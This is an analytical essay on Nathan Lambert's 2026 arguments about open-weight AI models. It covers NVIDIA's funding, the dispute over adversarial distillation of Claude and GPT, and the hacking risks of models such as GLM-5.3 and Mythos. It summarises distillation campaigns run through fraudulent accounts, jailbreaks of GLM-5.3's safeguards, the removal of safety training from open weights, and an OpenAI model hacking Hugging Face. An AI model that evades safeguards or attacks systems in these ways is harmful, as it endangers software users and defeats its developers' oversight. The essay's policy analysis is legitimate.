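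NVIDIA's motive is more durable. It sells chips, and a few very large customers could design their own and cut into its profits. If many companies train and run models, NVIDIA has more buyers and each has less power over it. In August 2026, Interconnects put NVIDIA's investment in the open ecosystem at $26 billion. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has campaigned for open models, and in July he backed a letter urging the US government to support open weights over strict regulation, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Uses X Debut To Push Open-Weight AI Models*.

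When Huang resigned in November, Lambert called it a major setback and predicted that the funding would "very likely dry up". NVIDIA's financial interest had not changed, he wrote, but open models were one of Huang's more ambitious personal bets, and Huang had been willing to use his influence to protect them. Nine days after Lambert published this on 14 November, NVIDIA's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. That removed the immediate reason for the prediction, but Lambert's reaction still shows how much he thinks American open models depend on one executive.

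Lambert would like the United States to have an open developer at the frontier, but money alone may not produce one. In the same post, he agreed with Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, that the shortage is of talent, because most of the best people already work for a few large laboratories. Amazon has since released Ergo, and Lambert thinks its motive resembles NVIDIA's because Amazon also makes chips.

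In the March conversation, Lambert also described a possible consortium in which many large companies would each give millions of dollars for a model that none would pay for alone. For comparison, Ai2's budget was around $100 million. Ball suggested that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds could also contribute. Neither was enthusiastic. Lambert expected a consortium to take years to start, and both thought a single global one would produce worse AI.

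### The distillation dispute

Some open developers may be reducing their costs by training on the outputs of closed models. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is common and often legitimate, for example when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large laboratories' industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities without permission.

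On 12 July 2026, in *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using regulation to protect its own business. Anthropic had recently accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from its model Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Lambert allowed that Anthropic's campaign might have begun with a genuine business concern, but he wrote that the company had shared little technical evidence and would gain a great deal if the government banned the Chinese developers it accused. He thought its proposals amounted to a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, which would destroy the American businesses built on them. He also argued that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as it claims, the company should be able to secure its own API, and he was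 still waiting for it to explain why it couldn't. He wanted the laboratories to deal with distillation themselves.

Anthropic had offered an explanation in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request could look harmless, and when Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly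 half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic gives two reasons for government involvement. It argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original, so dangerous abilities could spread without protection, and more widely if their developers publish the weights. It also argues that distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up despite American export controls on advanced chips, which makes the controls look less effective than they are. In that document it asked for a coordinated response from industry, cloud providers and policymakers, but not for a ban on open models. Lambert objects to what he thinks the proposals would do in practice.

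OpenAI has made a similar case. In February it told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an operation to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working a model does before its final answer. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

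OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents distillation as a safety issue. O'Shei (2026), *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that models trained on the exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it. This supports OpenAI's claim that leaked reasoning can pass on abilities with dangerous uses. O'Shei objects that customers also need the reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

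The companies' technical progress since July supports Lambert's proposed remedy. In October, Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers could collect by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported that, in its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If these results hold up against real attackers, the laboratories can prevent much of this distillation without new restrictions on open models.

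But distillation also complicates Lambert's argument about competition. He wrote in February that it probably accounted for a large part of open models' ability to keep up, and Artzi observes that open developers would then be relying on closed companies for funding. Lambert thought distillation was becoming less relevant as developers turned to the trial and error of reinforcement learning. There is some reason to doubt that, since Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and says distillers also use it to generate practice tasks.

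Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models. The new defences may help show this. If Chinese developers get far less data from Claude and GPT but still keep up, they needed distillation less than Anthropic and OpenAI have argued. If they fall behind, open models were a less independent source of competition than Lambert and Xu suggested.

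## Lambert's replies to the argument from misuse

The main argument for restricting open models is that criminals and hostile governments can download them as easily as researchers can. It has four premises:

1. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them or monitor how people use them.
2. A sufficiently capable model gives attackers material help.
3. Open models will become that capable before defences are ready.
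4. Restricting the release of such models would keep the capability from attackers.

Lambert largely accepts the premise about recall and disputes the other three. Most of the debate in 2026 has been about hacking, because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April. Mythos could find flaws in software and, without human help, build working attacks on them (exploits). Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

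### Weights that nobody can recall

In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) acknowledged that releasing a model's weights is a "one-way door". He wrote the post in August, after an OpenAI model still in development had hacked Hugging Face, and he thought the incident strengthened the case for open models. The attacking model came from a closed developer, and Hugging Face defended itself with an open model because closed models restricted security work. In July, Lambert had also argued that closed models are less secure than people assume, because outsiders keep getting around their safeguards and access controls.

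This narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't remove it. The maker of a closed model can still close an attacker's account or tighten the model's safeguards, which Amazon cannot do for the altered copies of Ergo.

The difference is large for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not work on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Saxe (2026), a security specialist on Lambert's side of the policy debate, makes a similar point in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe wrote that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on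 closed models, where dedicated teams watch for and block them. Attackers can also strip the safety training from an open model and train it further for attacks. Lambert expected attackers to be able to train deliberately malicious models within three to six months or more, though he thought the shortage of computing power would slow them down.

### Past alarms and marginal risk

Lambert's oldest reply is that people have issued such warnings before. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, he recalled the fears about open models in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, and in 2023, when it released GPT-4. He wrote that both waves of fear "came and went". In 2024 he had gone further and claimed that many of the predicted risks had been "disproven".

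The research of the time does not support that word. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the evidence on marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and existing technology. Measuring it requires naming a specific threat, establishing how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then showing what the open model changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies had not done this and that the evidence was insufficient to say how large the marginal risk was. That counts equally against confident warnings and against claims that anyone has disproven them. They also point out that a marginal risk can be large. An open model could add very little to the spread of disinformation and a great deal to some other harm.

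A false alarm about GPT-2 also reveals little about a far more capable model. Lambert recognized this in April, when he called the Mythos case "more nuanced" than the earlier ones because the risks people had feared from GPT-4, especially biological ones, were more hypothetical, while attacks on software are a clear and present problem. He also wrote that open image models had already crossed a red line by letting people make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. So at least one kind of misuse had turned out to be real, and open weights had played a part in it.

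Lambert made his most important concession in the April post, where he acknowledged "a chance that cybersecurity abuse is a red line" that would make it "morally grey" to release text models above some level of ability. He still thought it too early to call this a reason to stop progress in open models. He wanted researchers to measure how far open models trail closed ones at hacking specifically, and he was willing to consider regulating that narrow ability if defences turned out to be weak.

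### The cost of running a Mythos

Lambert also argued that few attackers could use an open-weight Mythos. They would need the weights, the software that gives the model its tools, and enough chips to run it. He guessed that Mythos might have around 8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), when the largest open models had about 1 trillion. Running it would take something like 100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to take these figures as fact. He concluded that such a model would give the best attackers better tools but "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

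The estimate is reasonable for a model of that size. At one byte per parameter, 8 trillion parameters fill a hundred chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But GLM-5.3 has only 743 billion parameters, according to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents. The same arithmetic gives a very different result:

| | Lambert's guess for Mythos | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 trillion | 743 billion |
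| H100 chips needed to hold the weights | About 100 | About 10 |
| Daily cost at Lambert's rate | $10,000 | About $1,000 |

Neither column includes the extra memory a model needs while it works, so the real costs would be somewhat higher. An attacker doesn't have to rent the chips, because hosting companies sell access to GLM-5.3 by the request.

GLM-5.3 is worse at hacking than the best closed models. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, it scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits by itself, and Lambert later agreed that it had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Reaching that threshold evidently did not take as large a model as he had imagined.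 The reason is in his own post, where he suspected that most hacking ability comes from being extremely good at coding, which developers can teach with public data, and expected open models to stay fairly close to closed ones in that area.

### How much time defenders have

If open models always arrive later than closed ones, defenders get some warning. Lambert called it "a total blessing" that open developers took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory could do. Members of Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by Anthropic's count.

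The warning was shorter than he expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. An open model with broadly similar abilities to Mythos Preview was therefore released less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. (Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.) The Five Eyes intelligence allies already no longer expected a long delay. In June their cybersecurity agencies called on organisations to prepare, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took them to believe that governments could no longer confine these abilities to benign users.

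Lambert replies that open models help defenders too, and that software companies have more resources than most attackers and will probably adopt the models faster. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, own more chips and can check their code before they release it. He also says that AI tools for tricking people into giving up passwords have been available for years but haven't transformed what attackers do. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open source projects, which gives some idea of what a defender can do with such a model.

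But a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it and get the fix to users, and Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do in the meantime. In a September podcast, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert and Denain, who leads insights at Epoch, debated whether open or closed models are safer (Lambert, 2026). The following month, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported on Epoch's experiments with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.

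Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. An attacker can study a fix to find the flaw, then attack people who don't yet have the update. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

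In the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine the flaw that the published fix repaired with a separate, unpublished one to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the release of 27 October. The researchers had also spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment, so a newcomer with $1,000 could not simply have repeated it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same total spending. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

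Ament and colleagues' results weaken Lambert's reply about cost, since a criminal group could afford even the full research budget. They also complicate his hope that defenders will benefit first. As defenders use AI to repair more flaws, they publish more fixes for attackers to study, and the benefit depends on how quickly users get the updates. Mozilla and Google now release updates weekly, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days to develop. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

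### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Lambert's boldest claim, in *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken* (6 October), was that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He thought people who predicted that current open models would cripple digital infrastructure were "set up to be wrong".

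A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including one called PHP2Shell and a long-standing flaw in GitLab, a service that many programmers use to store code. People began to call the wave "Black October". In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), published on 25 October, Lambert and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong. Lambert gave a fuller answer five days later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

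Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by the claim, "but I'm nervous about it", and stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had discussed a new era of instability in reasonable terms. But he still thought others had exaggerated, and quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

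Lambert distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and by that standard his argument was reasonable. He pointed out that even Epoch's Firefox exploit was one step in a longer process, because an attacker still has to get people to visit the page. He also doubted that anyone able to cause mass harm was willing to try. He thought hostile states had probably used the models to steal information quietly, which would be a serious harm that left little public evidence.

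Black October doesn't show that Lambert was wrong about open models in particular. Defenders are often the first to find the vulnerabilities that are disclosed, and he expected, with great uncertainty, that closed models had found most of them. Nobody has published a breakdown by open and closed models.

Lambert's argument is weaker when he extends it from GLM-5.3 to Mythos. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Glasswing's members had been repairing software for more than four months. If the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had them when that work began. A quiet September with GLM-5.3 therefore can't show that April would have been quiet too, and the head start may be part of the reason September was quiet. Lambert had called the lag a blessing because of this delay.

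In mid-November he wrote that there had still been no major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model, but that it was "a matter of when, not if".

### What a ban would achieve

Lambert argues that even if open models help attackers, a national ban would not stop attackers from using them. If the United States banned a Chinese model and China did not, attackers could still download it, while American companies and researchers who obey the law would lose it. He thinks only a global agreement could limit open models, and that governments are not close to one. In August he added that somebody would eventually build an equally capable model and ignore the ban, and that in the meantime people would have less reason to prepare.

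Lambert is probably right that a ban in one country would not stop determined attackers from getting the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Lambert's statements about delay are also in tension. In April he thought several months between a closed and an open release made everyone safer, but in August he dismissed a ban because it would only "delay the inevitable". These views are compatible if a ban makes defenders complacent, but he gives no evidence that it would. Glasswing is a modest counterexample, because its members worked hard while the model was restricted.

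Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, argued in *AI #179 Part 2*, from the summer, that open frontier models are unsafe because anyone can remove their restrictions, and that "nothing can fix this". Once models at the level of Mythos became open, he expected people to repair some software in time and live with some damage. He admitted that the level at which open models become dangerous had proven higher than he expected. For research, he favoured letting selected outsiders examine a model's internals without putting the weights online. That would meet part of Lambert's case for openness, though the developer would still choose who got access.

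Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning Chinese models in America would not address the risks it worries about most. Anthropic wants to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to allow release only after the developer has reduced the dangers. This could still block the release of the strongest open models, because a dangerous open model could never pass such a test if Mowshowitz is right that nobody can make its safeguards last.

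Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights and reaches a conclusion closer to Lambert's on what to do now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August, he predicted that criminals would use open models to do billions of dollars of damage and that governments would then panic and ban them. But he thought campaigning for a ban beforehand would use up political capital and fail. He considered waiting acceptable if the first serious harm was small enough to survive and large enough to make governments act. He thought this was true of hacking but was less sure about biological weapons, where attacks are so rare that there might be no small one to serve as a warning before AI made them vastly more deadly. He would be shocked if defenders kept up well enough to avoid a ban, but he thought the benefits of open models justified letting them try.

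On 12 July, Lambert wrote that the most likely action was a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model meaningfully better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected this within six months, by mid-January 2027. On 24 July, companies published the letter for open weights that Jensen Huang backed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Amazon and eventually OpenAI.

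By early December the forecast had not come true. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 after a voluntary delay, and Amazon had published Ergo. Interconnects had reported new regulatory controls in the United States and China in October, but on 2 December Lambert still said a ban on Chinese open models "could happen". He thought a single cyberattack by one of them would be enough.
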